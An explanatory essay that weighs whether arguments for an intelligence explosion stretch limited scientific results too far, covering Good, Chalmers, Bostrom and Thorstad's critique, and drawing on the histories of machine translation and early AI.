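# Do arguments for an intelligence explosion stretch limited scientific results too far?

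## What is an intelligence explosion, and what is the objection to forecasting one?

An intelligence explosion is a predicted period of rapid, accelerating growth in machine intelligence that would begin once artificial intelligence (AI) systems can design better AI systems. The idea dates from the 1960s, and nobody has yet observed such an event. Forecasters cite what AI systems can already do, how quickly those abilities have grown and, more recently, AI's role in AI research. Critics reply that these findings hold only under particular conditions, and that the forecasts extend them far beyond what they support.

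### Good's argument

The best-known statement of the idea is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British statistician I. J. Good. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design even better machines, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. Good called such a machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

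This argument depends mostly on the definition. A machine that beats every person at every intellectual task must also beat them at building machines, since that is one of the tasks. But the definition leaves open whether anyone can build the first such machine, how much better its successor would be, and how long each round of design would take. Good offered guesses on these points and labelled them as guesses. He thought it "fairly probable" that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human intellect, they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. In his conclusions, which he described as primarily his own opinions, he judged it "more probable than not" that such a machine would exist within the twentieth century.

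Good (1962) gave an earlier, looser version of the argument in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, which shows what evidence he had. He began with the programs of the day, which could play draughts and prove elementary theorems. One had proved that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal by comparing the triangle with its mirror image, which Good gave as an example of a proof better than the programmers would have thought of. He then imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He supposed that engineers could probably reach the level of a human baby at many times the expense, and the level of the baby Newton for a small percentage more. They could educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. The result would be "an explosive development in science", by which he meant one far faster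 than any before it. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

Both dates passed without an ultraintelligent machine, which shows that the draughts and geometry results were little guide to when one would arrive. The missed dates do not refute the 1965 argument, which is about what such a machine would do, whenever it arrives.

### The terms

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which each generation of AI builds a more capable successor. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues recount Good's proposal that machines could make themselves smarter and then "spot still further opportunities for improvement". Some writers reserve the term for a system that designs and develops its successor with no human intervention, as The Indian Express does in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. By that definition,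 an AI company whose staff use AI in their research has not reached recursive self-improvement, however much faster they work.

Self-improvement can also continue without an explosion, because an explosion requires the growth rate to rise. If some measure of AI ability doubles every year, it grows about a thousandfold in ten years, at a steady rate. If instead the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the same growth takes just under two years, and nine of the ten doublings happen in the second year. An observer at the end of the first year would have seen one doubling in either case and could not have told the two apart.

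A superintelligence is a system far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Good's ultraintelligent machine is almost the same, but it surpasses humans at all such tasks. The singularity is the break in human history that forecasters expect an intelligence explosion to cause. For Vinge, a science-fiction writer and computer scientist whose essay helped popularize the term, "superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and without it there would only be an abundance of new technology. Muehlhauser (2012), who defends the idea of an intelligence explosion, writes that in his sense it requires only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans. Evidence that would support forecasting a very capable program may fall well short of supporting a forecast of a break in history, so it matters which one a forecaster means.

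### From evidence to forecast

Modern forecasters have much more evidence than Good had in 1962. Most of it consists of qualified results, which are scientific findings that hold for a stated task, population, measure or set of conditions. To get from such a result to an intelligence explosion, a forecaster has to extrapolate, or extend a finding or trend beyond the range in which anyone has observed it. The argument has five steps.

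1. Result: an AI system performs well on some task, under stated conditions.
2. Continued trend: later systems go on improving at the observed rate, past the range of the measurements.
3. General research ability: skill at the measured tasks stands for skill at AI research as a whole.
4. Self-sustaining feedback: AI systems that do research produce better AI researchers, and the process keeps itself going.
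5. Endpoint: the process continues until it reaches the final state that the forecaster claims, such as superintelligence or a transformed economy.

In an invented example, a laboratory builds a program that rewrites other programs to run faster. The staff test it on 200 programs of about 100 lines each, timing them and automatically checking that their output has not changed. It speeds up nine in ten of them. The result is sound, and anyone with the same programs can repeat the test. It holds for short programs when the goal is clear and success is easy to check.

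A year later a new version does equally well on programs of 200 lines, and the year after that on 400. Someone extrapolates this trend to ten doublings from the start, or about 100,000 lines, which in this example is enough to cover all the code the laboratory uses to train its AI. The staff have measured two of those doublings, and the forecast needs eight more. Those may well happen, but the parts of a long program depend on one another in ways that the parts of a short one do not, and tests on 400 lines reveal little about the problems this could cause.

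The test also covers only part of what AI research requires. Speeding up code that someone else has picked out is useful, but researchers also have to decide which question deserves a month of computer time, and whether a disappointing experiment means a bad idea or a careless trial. Measuring how fast code runs doesn't test those judgments. Anyone who moves from "it can handle 100,000 lines" to "it can do AI research" assumes that a program with the tested skill also has the untested ones.

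Suppose that it does, and the laboratory sets the system to improve its own training, obtains a better system, and hands the job to that one. Whether the loop sustains itself depends on how the gains change from round to round. If the first round brings a gain of 40 percent and each later gain is half the one before, the total never gets much beyond double the starting point. If every round brings 40 percent and takes less time than the round before, growth keeps accelerating. Both cases begin with the same 40 percent gain, so the laboratory could not tell them apart from the first round's gain alone.

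An intelligence explosion could happen without producing the specific results a forecaster predicted. For example, a forecaster might predict a system far better than the best people in law, physics and medicine, and cures for most diseases within ten years. The system might become superb at making AI but not reach that level in other fields. Or it might master medical theory but still have to wait for clinical trials, which take years because illnesses take years to run their course.

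Real forecasts can move from a measurement of AI progress to a prediction of superintelligence in a few lines. In November 2026, Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, discussed an estimate by her colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, that the AI company Anthropic had improved its models about twice as fast over the past year as in the year before. If the acceleration compounds, she wrote, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". Her own qualifiers, "if" and "naive", show where the forecast goes beyond the measurement and relies on assumptions.

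### The objection

Critics of such forecasts object that the evidence for a result gives less support to each further step in the argument, from a continued trend to general research ability and on to the endpoint, because each step adds an assumption that the original test did not examine. They can make this objection without denying any of the results or claiming that superintelligence is impossible. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, for instance, asks advocates of an explosion for much stronger arguments but does not call one physically impossible. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann made a similar complaint about the singularity forecasts of the 2000s.

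Critics disagree about what is wrong with these forecasts. Some think the evidence is too narrow, because the tasks that are easiest to measure have a definite answer and much of the work that matters has none. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, has this reservation about METR's estimate, although he considers the central finding significant. In the invented example, the same objection applies to treating a program that produces faster code as a researcher.

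One can accept that AI systems will do real research and still expect the growth to stop. Trends in technology flatten out when they meet a physical limit or when the easy improvements run out. Defenders of the explosion accept this. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom writes of Moore's law, the long-running doubling in the power of computer chips, that "sooner or later it must fail". The dispute is about when a trend will end and whether the process will have gone far enough by then. In 1962, Good allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, in which case people would have to make do with machines that were "merely fantastically useful", though he thought it more likely than not that no such ceiling existed.

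The remaining version concerns the endpoint, which may need more than intelligence. Experiments take time, factories take money and land, and some problems may resist even a very clever investigator. An editor of the volume in which Good published his 1962 essay added a note to this effect at the end of it. Some scientific problems, the editor wrote, might be so hard that even an excellent machine mind would need many years to get anywhere with them. (The editor's example was psychical research, which has not aged well, but the point does not depend on it.)

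These objections call for different evidence. If AI systems did well at open-ended research with no answer key, that would largely answer the objection about narrowness, but it wouldn't shorten clinical trials. Refuting one objection therefore doesn't refute the others, and even a correct objection doesn't show that every forecast fails.

Defenders have three general replies. First, they argue that researchers have measured the trends in AI ability, so extending them is ordinary forecasting. Second, they argue that AI systems already do part of the work of AI research, so the feedback that critics call speculative has begun. Third, they argue that nobody knows what future research will find, so critics cannot rule out the later steps.

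### Why the steps multiply

A forecast that depends on every step in a chain is less probable than it feels, because the doubts accumulate. Take someone who is fairly confident at each point and puts the chance of every step at 80 percent, given that the steps before it have succeeded. Imagine 100 possible futures. The result holds up in 80 of them. The trend continues in 80 percent of those 80, which leaves 64. Measured skill turns out to stand for general research ability in about 51, the feedback sustains itself in about 41, and the process reaches the endpoint in about 33. In symbols,

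0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

The figure of 80 percent is only an illustration, and the forecast is very sensitive to it. If each step has a 95 percent chance, the forecast is about 77 percent, but at 50 percent a step it is about 3 percent. Two people who disagree moderately about each step can therefore reach very different forecasts.

Each probability in the calculation has to assume that the earlier steps have succeeded. In the example, the feedback sustains itself in 41 futures out of 100, so its outright probability is 41 percent, which already includes the doubts about the first three steps. Multiplying the outright probabilities (80, 64, 51, 41 and 33 percent) would count the same doubts repeatedly and give less than 4 percent. Critics can also go wrong by dividing the chain into more steps without raising the probability of each one. Ten steps at 80 percent come to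 11 percent, but describing the same forecast in more detail doesn't make it less likely, so each smaller step should get a higher probability.

A product of 33 percent would still justify taking the forecast seriously, because a one-in-three chance of the largest change in human history would deserve a great deal of attention. The 33 percent is also only the chance that this one chain holds. The chance of reaching superintelligence is higher if there are other ways to get there. Human researchers might do it through slow, steady work, with no self-sustaining feedback and so no explosion. If this second route had a 20 percent chance of success, independent of the first, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 46 percent. The real increase would probably be smaller, since different routes tend to share some obstacles.

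Good wrote in 1962 that if machines turned out to have a ceiling, the main hope for an explosive development in the sciences and arts would lie with specially bred men and women. He thought these geniuses might then get the machines past the ceiling.

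## Do the philosophical arguments avoid extrapolation?

Some people who argue for an intelligence explosion try, as Good did, to deduce it from general premises about minds and machines rather than extrapolate from a measured trend. If the deduction works, it doesn't matter how narrow today's results are. The two leading arguments of this kind since Good's come from the philosophers David Chalmers, in 2010, and Nick Bostrom, in 2014.

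### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, states his argument in terms of three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, exceeds that human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse.

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
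3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line of Chalmers's argument includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a shortage of energy or a decision not to build them. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers rejected using hardware trends to predict when human-level AI would arrive, because he thought the main obstacle was software. He said he would be surprised to see it within three decades, but put the chance of it arriving before 2100 at over one half.

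He gives two grounds for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to simulate closely, and a close enough simulation would behave as intelligently as the original. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster.

For the second premise, he relies on the idea of an extendible method, which is a way of making intelligent systems that can itself be easily improved. Biological reproduction makes human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Programming and machine learning are probably extendible. His evidence is the history of computing, in which each product soon becomes obsolete. This is a modest extrapolation, because he needs only one more improvement of a familiar sort.

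The third premise requires much more. Chalmers imagines a chain of systems, each built by the one before and more intelligent than its builder by at least a fixed ratio. Such a chain must eventually exceed any given level of intelligence. Chalmers marks most of the supporting claims as true by definition, but one is substantive: if a system is significantly more intelligent than its maker, it can create something significantly more intelligent than anything its maker could. The general form of this assumption, which he calls the proportionality thesis, is that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

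If every generation gains 10 percent, the total increase is more than a hundredfold after 49 generations. Chalmers also considers gains that halve with each generation. If the first gain is 10 percent, the total never gets much above 21 percent. His argument only needs the proportionality thesis to hold within one class of systems until they reach superintelligence, and he doesn't claim that it holds for every system or forever.

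Faster hardware could shorten the process. Suppose each machine takes two years of its own working time to build a successor 10 percent more intelligent and twice as fast. The first round takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and an infinite number of rounds would fit into four years. Chalmers notes that physical law prevents this from continuing forever, but he thinks intelligence could still far exceed the human level before reaching a limit.

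In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers answered 26 commentaries on his earlier paper. The computer scientist Drew McDermott had objected that a series of ever-smaller gains reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions exclude such a series, because every step must be at least as large as the first. He is right about the definitions, but they can't guarantee that the next system in the chain will exist. Chalmers acknowledged that he had no conclusive argument that it will. He thought the prospects for a full-blown singularity might depend largely on the proportionality thesis and on what he called the structure of intelligence space, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on them.

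Chalmers also passed on a parody from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley. A superteacher is defined as someone trained to surpass every existing teacher at every teaching activity. Training teachers is a teaching activity, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. The parody closely follows the wording of Good's argument, yet hardly anyone expects a teaching explosion. He suggests that a teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, and that the capacity of the human brain may limit the gains. A defender of Good's argument can reply that designing AI differs from teaching in these respects. That may be true, but it is a claim about how AI design works, and it doesn't follow from Good's definition.

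### Bostrom's model

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom replaces the chain of generations with an equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance, or dI/dt = O/R.

Optimization power is the design effort going into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit from its current level. In the version that Thorstad discusses, intelligence first doubles after 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after about 17.9 months, and grows without bound as time approaches 18 months.

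To get there, Bostrom supposes that people apply a constant effort, c, and that the system's capacity doubles every 18 months, which he thought roughly in line with the history of computing. When something doubles at a steady pace, each month's gain is proportional to the level it has already reached. If constant effort brings ever larger gains, then each unit of gain must be getting easier, and recalcitrance must fall as 1/I. The equation becomes

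dI/dt = c × I,

and the doubling time fixes c at ln 2 / 18, or about 0.039 per month.

The system then joins in the work. If it contributes effort in proportion to its own intelligence, total effort rises to c + I, and

dI/dt = (c + I) × I.

Bostrom's figures come out if the clock starts when the system contributes exactly as much as the people do, so that I = c. If x is the number of times intelligence has multiplied since then, the time taken is

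t = 18 × log₂(2x / (x + 1)) months.

For a doubling, x is 2 and t is 18 × log₂(4/3), or about 7.5 months. For a thousandfold increase, t is about 17.97 months. As x grows without limit, the fraction approaches 2, its logarithm approaches 1, and t approaches 18 months.

If the system contributed nothing, its intelligence would only have doubled by month 18. The rest of the growth comes from adding the system's own effort and assuming that recalcitrance keeps falling as 1/I. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading guide to the book, says Bostrom's curve for the transition to superintelligence is probably an example, not a prediction. But Bostrom does argue that the transition is highly likely to be fast (minutes to days) or moderate (months or years) rather than slow (decades or centuries).

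### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity that doubles at regular intervals grows exponentially, which can be slow. Thorstad points out that at 2 percent a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, growth is hyperbolic, and the quantity passes every finite level by a fixed date.

Bostrom's equation can produce either kind, depending on what happens to recalcitrance. Suppose a system supplies all the effort for its own improvement, in proportion to its intelligence. It starts with one unit of intelligence and at first gains intelligence at a rate of one unit a year.

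| Recalcitrance as intelligence rises | Equation | Growth | Time to a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls in inverse proportion | dI/dt = I² | Hyperbolic | Just under 1 year |
| Stays the same | dI/dt = I | Exponential | 6.9 years |
| Rises in proportion | dI/dt = 1 | Linear | 999 years |

In all three cases the system improves itself without outside help, so each has the feedback that Good described, but only the first looks like an explosion. A temporary fall in recalcitrance is not enough either, because the forecast depends on steep growth lasting until machines far surpass people. Thorstad directs most of his criticism at this premise of sustained growth.

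Thorstad's main example is world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, with growth that was at times roughly hyperbolic. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a model in which continued growth of this kind would make the population infinite by 2026. The actual figure for 2026 is about 8.3 billion. Growth slowed as families had fewer children, and Thorstad cites a 2019 United Nations projection in which the population levels off at around 11 billion by 2100. Von Foerster's model described past growth well enough, but it had no term for the changes that would end the pattern.

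### Thorstad's reasons for doubt

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that machines may approach human level. He then gives five reasons to doubt that their intelligence would keep growing at an accelerating rate. The most general is that the claim of such growth is extraordinary and so requires extraordinary evidence.

Another problem is that good ideas become harder to find, because researchers make the easy discoveries first. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same shortage of easy discoveries as human ones.

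Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the remaining tenth, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Improving hardware involves mining, building factories and generating power, and any of these could delay the rest. He points to physical limits as a related problem, because the transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom and packing them more tightly makes chips overheat. He adds that new chip plants cost billions of dollars.

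Thorstad's remaining reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power had grown exponentially while performance had improved at best linearly. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had kept pace, he observes, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which he doubts many readers will believe.

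This last argument depends on the scale. Chess and Go players receive Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. By the standard formula, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. If a program gains 400 points a decade, its rating rises linearly, but its odds against an opponent with a fixed rating multiply by ten every decade. Thorstad invites defenders to name a plausible measure that shows exponential gains, and the odds of winning are at least a candidate. They may be a poor measure of intelligence, but the rating isn't obviously a better one. Chalmers had already conceded that if his argument works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on a rescaled version, such as a logarithmic one. For the forecast, the useful scale would measure how much AI research a system can do, and neither chess measure comes close to that.

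### His replies to Chalmers and Bostrom

To defend the proportionality thesis, Chalmers cites Alan Turing, a founder of computer science. He writes that a relatively small difference in design ability between Turing and an average human seems to have led to the difference between a computer and "nothing of importance". Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the beginning of the field, when easy discoveries were plentiful, so it is weak evidence about the fiftieth round of self-improvement. He adds that Chalmers shifts from intelligence to design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was and still could not have designed a computer.

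Both points are sound, and they weaken the support for the thesis but don't show that it is false. Thorstad overstates what Chalmers needs, though, when he objects that one observation can't show growth continuing "indefinitely", since the argument requires only a finite number of generations. Chalmers also argues, without relying on Turing, that there are so many ways to build a mind that a designer stuck on one could switch to another. But he offers no evidence about how large the gains would be after the switch. So Chalmers avoids extending a curve, but he still extends a relation between intelligence and design ability to machines far outside the range in which anyone has observed it.

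Bostrom gives several reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Someone might simulate a human brain and then quickly find ways to speed it up, or give a system far more to read, or move it to better hardware. Thorstad finds all this plausible but sees no reason to think the improvements would be large and lasting enough to produce a superintelligence. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 6*, a reader similarly argues that spare hardware and unread text offer one-off gains that developers have probably already used up. Bostrom also suggests that one clever software insight might be enough, or that progress might speed up once a system can turn its general reasoning on itself. Thorstad replies that these suggestions merely restate the hypothesis.

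Thorstad also objects to the history behind the equation. Bostrom assumed that computing had improved at a steady pace under roughly constant effort. Thorstad cites economists who found that the research effort needed to keep doubling chip density rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and he concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

The eighteenfold rise refutes the assumption of constant effort. But if hardware capacity is the measure, it doesn't show that recalcitrance rose, because the economists counted effort per doubling and Bostrom defines recalcitrance as effort per unit of improvement. At one doubling every two years, capacity grew about three-million-fold over those 43 years. Eighteen times the effort was therefore producing absolute gains three million times larger, so the effort per unit fell by a factor of roughly 165,000. If capacity were the same as intelligence, and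 a system put in effort proportional to its capacity, that rate of decline would still be enough for hyperbolic growth.

Thorstad's conclusion follows if ability rises by equal steps each time hardware doubles, as the chess ratings suggest. On that scale, each step has taken more effort than the last, and recalcitrance has risen eighteenfold. The same history therefore implies either an enormous fall or a large rise in recalcitrance, depending on how one converts computing power into intelligence. Bostrom never defends the conversion he needs. Thorstad has evidence for his, but it comes from games and scientific computing, not AI design.

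### Does the hypothesis start out improbable?

Thorstad defines an extraordinary claim as one with a low prior probability, meaning a low probability before one looks at the evidence for it. On that definition, the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence follows from the probability calculus. It covers how people should update on evidence, but doesn't determine what probability they should start with. Suppose a finding is 20 times as likely if an intelligence explosion is coming as if one isn't. Someone who started at one chance in ten should then move to about 69 percent, while someone who started at one in a thousand should move to about 2 percent.

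Thorstad needs a separate argument for starting with a low probability, and he argues that growth this fast, sustained this long, would be highly unusual. As the population example shows, this is a good reason for caution about any long accelerating curve, but its strength depends on which cases one compares. Most growth processes run into limits, but in most of them the thing that grows doesn't also do the research that drives the growth, so a defender of the intelligence explosion can say that they are a poor guide. A critic can answer that nobody has a better one, and that human researchers also use the tools they invent to make further inventions.

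The other four reasons, which are scarce ideas, bottlenecks, physical limits and slow returns to computing power, could also support a low starting probability, since they all make sustained acceleration less likely. But then the appeal to extraordinary evidence is not a separate fifth reason, and anyone who lowers the probability both for these obstacles and because the claim is extraordinary may be counting the same doubts twice.

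Thorstad called the growth assumptions "implausible" in his 2022 draft but "undersupported" in the published paper. The second word fits his arguments better, since he mostly shows that Chalmers and Bostrom have not made their case. Elsewhere in the paper he goes further and says it should be uncontroversial that the hypothesis is false, but two philosophers' failure to prove the hypothesis isn't enough to establish that.

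### Weaker forecasts

Thorstad argues against the strong claim that self-improving machines will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He allows that falling research productivity may not severely threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. His bottleneck example also allows for a large change. If AI sped up nine-tenths of research and left the rest alone, the work could still go almost ten times faster, and a decade of progress would take little more than a year. Growth can also be large without becoming infinite. World population, for example, has more than doubled since 1975.

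In *Rebooting the singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson base their answer to recent philosophical critics on this difference. They separate a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one and argue that the weak version has better arguments behind it, faces less compelling objections, and is nearly as worrying for AI safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* reaches a similar conclusion. It calls the most extreme scenarios "highly improbable" but argues that self-improvement could credibly bring safety-relevant changes in a short time.

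This is a fair reply to anyone who treats Thorstad's paper as a refutation of every forecast of rapid AI progress. But it replaces the forecast that Good, Chalmers and Bostrom made with a weaker one, which doesn't support all of their conclusions. Bostrom argues that a single project could come to dominate the world because its system would pull ahead before anyone could respond. Thorstad points out that slower growth would give rivals time to compete and everyone else time to react. A forecaster who predicts less powerful machines must also show in detail how they could do as much damage. Chalmers partly answers this by arguing that a machine without much greater intelligence would still be many levels beyond us if it did in one second what the hundreds of geniuses of the Manhattan Project did in five years. But that would require an enormous gain in speed, and the bottleneck argument applies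 directly to speed.

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson defend the strong version too, with a mathematical model and evidence from machine learning. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* takes the same approach, using estimates to argue that AI software is probably improving faster than the research effort behind it is growing. These defences no longer rest on general premises, so the same questions about range and measurement apply to them as to any other forecast from data.

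These defenders need a premise about how much copies of an AI system add to research. Once a company has a system that can do AI research, it can run many instances, and Kirk-Giannini and Davidson assume by default in their model that research effort rises in proportion to the available computing power. A reader of the draft objected that identical systems are unlike additional human researchers, who each bring different training and ideas. Kirk-Giannini replied with a thought experiment in which a laboratory could duplicate a talented researcher, Ava, at will. Her copies would start with the same ideas but could retrain and develop new ones, whereas a laboratory that kept hiring people would have to accept weaker and weaker candidates. The reader agreed that a couple of extra Avas would raise output roughly in proportion, but expected a company staffed entirely by Avas to share all her blind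 spots. Kirk-Giannini remained confident that the proportional assumption was approximately right, but accepted that it was not strictly a conceptual truth.

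## Does an early success show that the goal can be reached?

Defenders who argue from data start with what AI systems have already done. In the 1960s the Israeli logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel warned against treating a limited early success as proof that the whole project will succeed, a mistake he called the fallacy of the first step. According to Forbes' *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (2023), he thought that getting a computer to do something badly usually takes much less time than getting it from there to doing it well.

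### Machine translation

Bar-Hillel (1962) drew this lesson from his own field. In *The Future of Machine Translation*, he recalls that the work progressed rapidly at first. By 1952 researchers had simulated by hand a program that used little more than a Russian-English dictionary. Its output was rough, but a reader who knew the subject could make sense of most of it with time and effort. The researchers soon learned how to handle idioms and fit a dictionary into a small memory. After a publicized American demonstration in 1954, the Soviet Union and then many other countries took up the work.

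By 1962 Bar-Hillel thought the field had reached an impasse. In the phrase "slow neutrons and protons", "slow" may or may not apply to the protons. A physicist can usually tell from background knowledge, and Bar-Hillel could not conceive of a computer having anything equivalent. He had made the same argument in *A Demonstration of the Non-Feasibility of Fully-Automatic High-Quality Machine Translation* (1959). In his best-known example, which Asia Times (2020) reprints, a boy finds his toy box: "The box was in the pen." Readers know that a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen, so they take "pen" to mean a playpen. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer work this out.

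He also calculated that a bad translation might waste more time than it saves. In his example, a translator takes two hours over a page of Russian, and 100 scientists each read the result in six minutes, for a total of ten hours. If the machine's version takes each of them twelve minutes, they spend twenty hours. The machine saves two hours of translating but adds ten hours of reading, and a faster machine would hardly change this.

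Official opinion soon turned against the field as well. In 1966 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation" (quoted in Hirst 2013). Kay (1973) recalls in *Automatic Translation of Natural Languages* that researchers had taken government money after promising high-quality translation within a very few years. As late as the 1990s, Macklovitch (1996) titled a paper *The Future of MT is Now and Bar-Hillel was (almost entirely) Right*.

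People now use machine translation every day, and current language models handle the toy box example easily. These systems learn from enormous collections of text, whereas the early researchers wrote dictionaries and grammatical rules by hand. Bar-Hillel had dismissed the use of learning machines for translation as premature at best. He was right that the methods of his day would not reach the goal, but he wrongly concluded that no other method would.

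### Dreyfus's history of first steps

In 2012 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who became the best-known critic of AI, published a history of the field organized around Bar-Hillel's fallacy. He argued that people who reason from a first step have already assumed that the last step will succeed. Someone who climbs a hill can't be sure of reaching the sky by continuing, because they may have overlooked a serious problem ahead.

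His first case is the work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. Dreyfus and Dreyfus (Hubert and his brother Stuart) write that by 1955 Newell and Simon had concluded that a computer's strings of bits could stand for anything, including features of the real world, and that a program could then supply rules for inferring new facts. They soon had programs that proved theorems in logic and solved puzzles. In 1957 Simon announced that there were now machines that think, learn and create, and predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Brey (2001) reports in *Hubert Dreyfus* that in 1965 Simon predicted computers would be able to do any task a human could by 1985. A computer did not beat the world chess champion until 1997, and no machine could do everything people do by 1985.

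Not everyone in the field made such predictions. In *Reply to Dreyfus's* (1986), John McCarthy accepted the Dreyfus brothers' history as roughly correct but said he had always thought AI was likely to be a difficult scientific problem. When he proposed giving programs common sense in 1958, Bar-Hillel told him he wasn't persuaded that anyone had taken even the first step towards it.

In 1984 Douglas Lenat began building Cyc, a database meant to give computers common sense. His staff typed in everyday knowledge that encyclopedias leave out, and he hoped that after about ten years Cyc would know enough to learn the rest by reading. University of Houston's *Dreyfus Class Presentation 1/26/98* (1998) places the project in the same tradition as Marvin Minsky's frames, which are data structures that list the essential and typical properties of a thing. Cyc became huge and had some practical uses,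 but it never acquired the common sense of an ordinary adult. Dreyfus thought that adding facts made it harder for the system to find the few that mattered in a given situation.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, tried to do without such a database. In the 1980s he built insect-like robots that could get around real rooms. Their sensors drove their motors fairly directly, with no detailed internal map. In the 1990s his group began building a humanoid robot called Cog, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who worked with them, wrote about the practical requirements for making a robot conscious. Cog never came close to human intelligence, although a company that Brooks co-founded sold millions of robot vacuum cleaners. Brooks (2018) wrote that AI had come nowhere near its original aspirations, which he took as a sign of how hard the goal was.

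Dreyfus presents the singularity forecast by the inventor Ray Kurzweil as the latest example. He sees it as a mix of religion and technology, in which materialists hope to escape death by turning themselves into information. That may describe some believers well, but their motives have no bearing on whether the forecast is true.

Dreyfus also concludes that there is no reason to think researchers are making progress towards AI, or even that AI is possible. The fallacy is to treat an early success as proof that an approach will reach the goal. His conclusion goes well beyond pointing out that mistake, because the failure of three approaches does not prove that no other approach can work. He had been more careful twenty years earlier. In *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), he declared that the attempt to produce general intelligence from rules and facts had failed, but added that the failure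 "does not mean that this sort of AI is impossible".

### Papert's reply

Long before this, Seymour Papert, a mathematician and one of the leaders of AI research at MIT, had complained in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968) that Dreyfus assessed projects only by their finished product. Papert writes that early aircraft builders made and flew whole machines, while the engineers working on supersonic airliners each dealt with a specific technical problem. As AI matured in the same way, an outsider who looked only for intelligent machines would mistake the change for stagnation.

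Papert's more serious charge is that Dreyfus took the failure of one algorithm to mean that the problem was unsolvable. Papert called this the Unthinkable Fallacy. In *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?*, Stager and Martinez explain a related distinction Papert drew between Turing Barriers and Theory Barriers. A Turing Barrier is an absolute limit on what any finite machine can compute, and mathematicians have proved that some exist. A Theory Barrier is a limit of current knowledge, so it can move. The two can look the same to someone facing them, and Stager and Martinez argue that Dreyfus kept mistaking Theory Barriers for Turing Barriers.

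According to Papert, Dreyfus also ignored the size of computers and drew conclusions about all digital machines from the small ones of the first decade. For example, Dreyfus thought draughts and chess differed in kind because programs played draughts well and chess badly. Papert accepts 7 as a plausible average for the number of legal moves in a draughts position and 30 for chess. At those averages, a program that examines every sequence six moves deep has to consider about 118,000 sequences (7⁶) in draughts and 729 million (30⁶) in chess, or about 6,200 times as many. That difference was enormous for a computer of the 1960s, but later machines became more than 6,200 times faster.

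Papert took some pleasure in reporting that Dreyfus had lost to a chess program written by Richard Greenblatt at MIT. Dreyfus had written that no chess program could play even amateur chess, and he protested that he was describing the programs of the time, not making a prediction. Papert asked whether Dreyfus would have made the statement had he known that a strong program was about to appear.

Papert's arguments show that Dreyfus had not proved the goal unreachable, but they do little to show that researchers were about to reach it. Papert could be overconfident too. According to Forbes, he suggested at a conference in October 1967 that anyone who failed to program a task within a year or two had only himself to blame, but good machine translation took decades.

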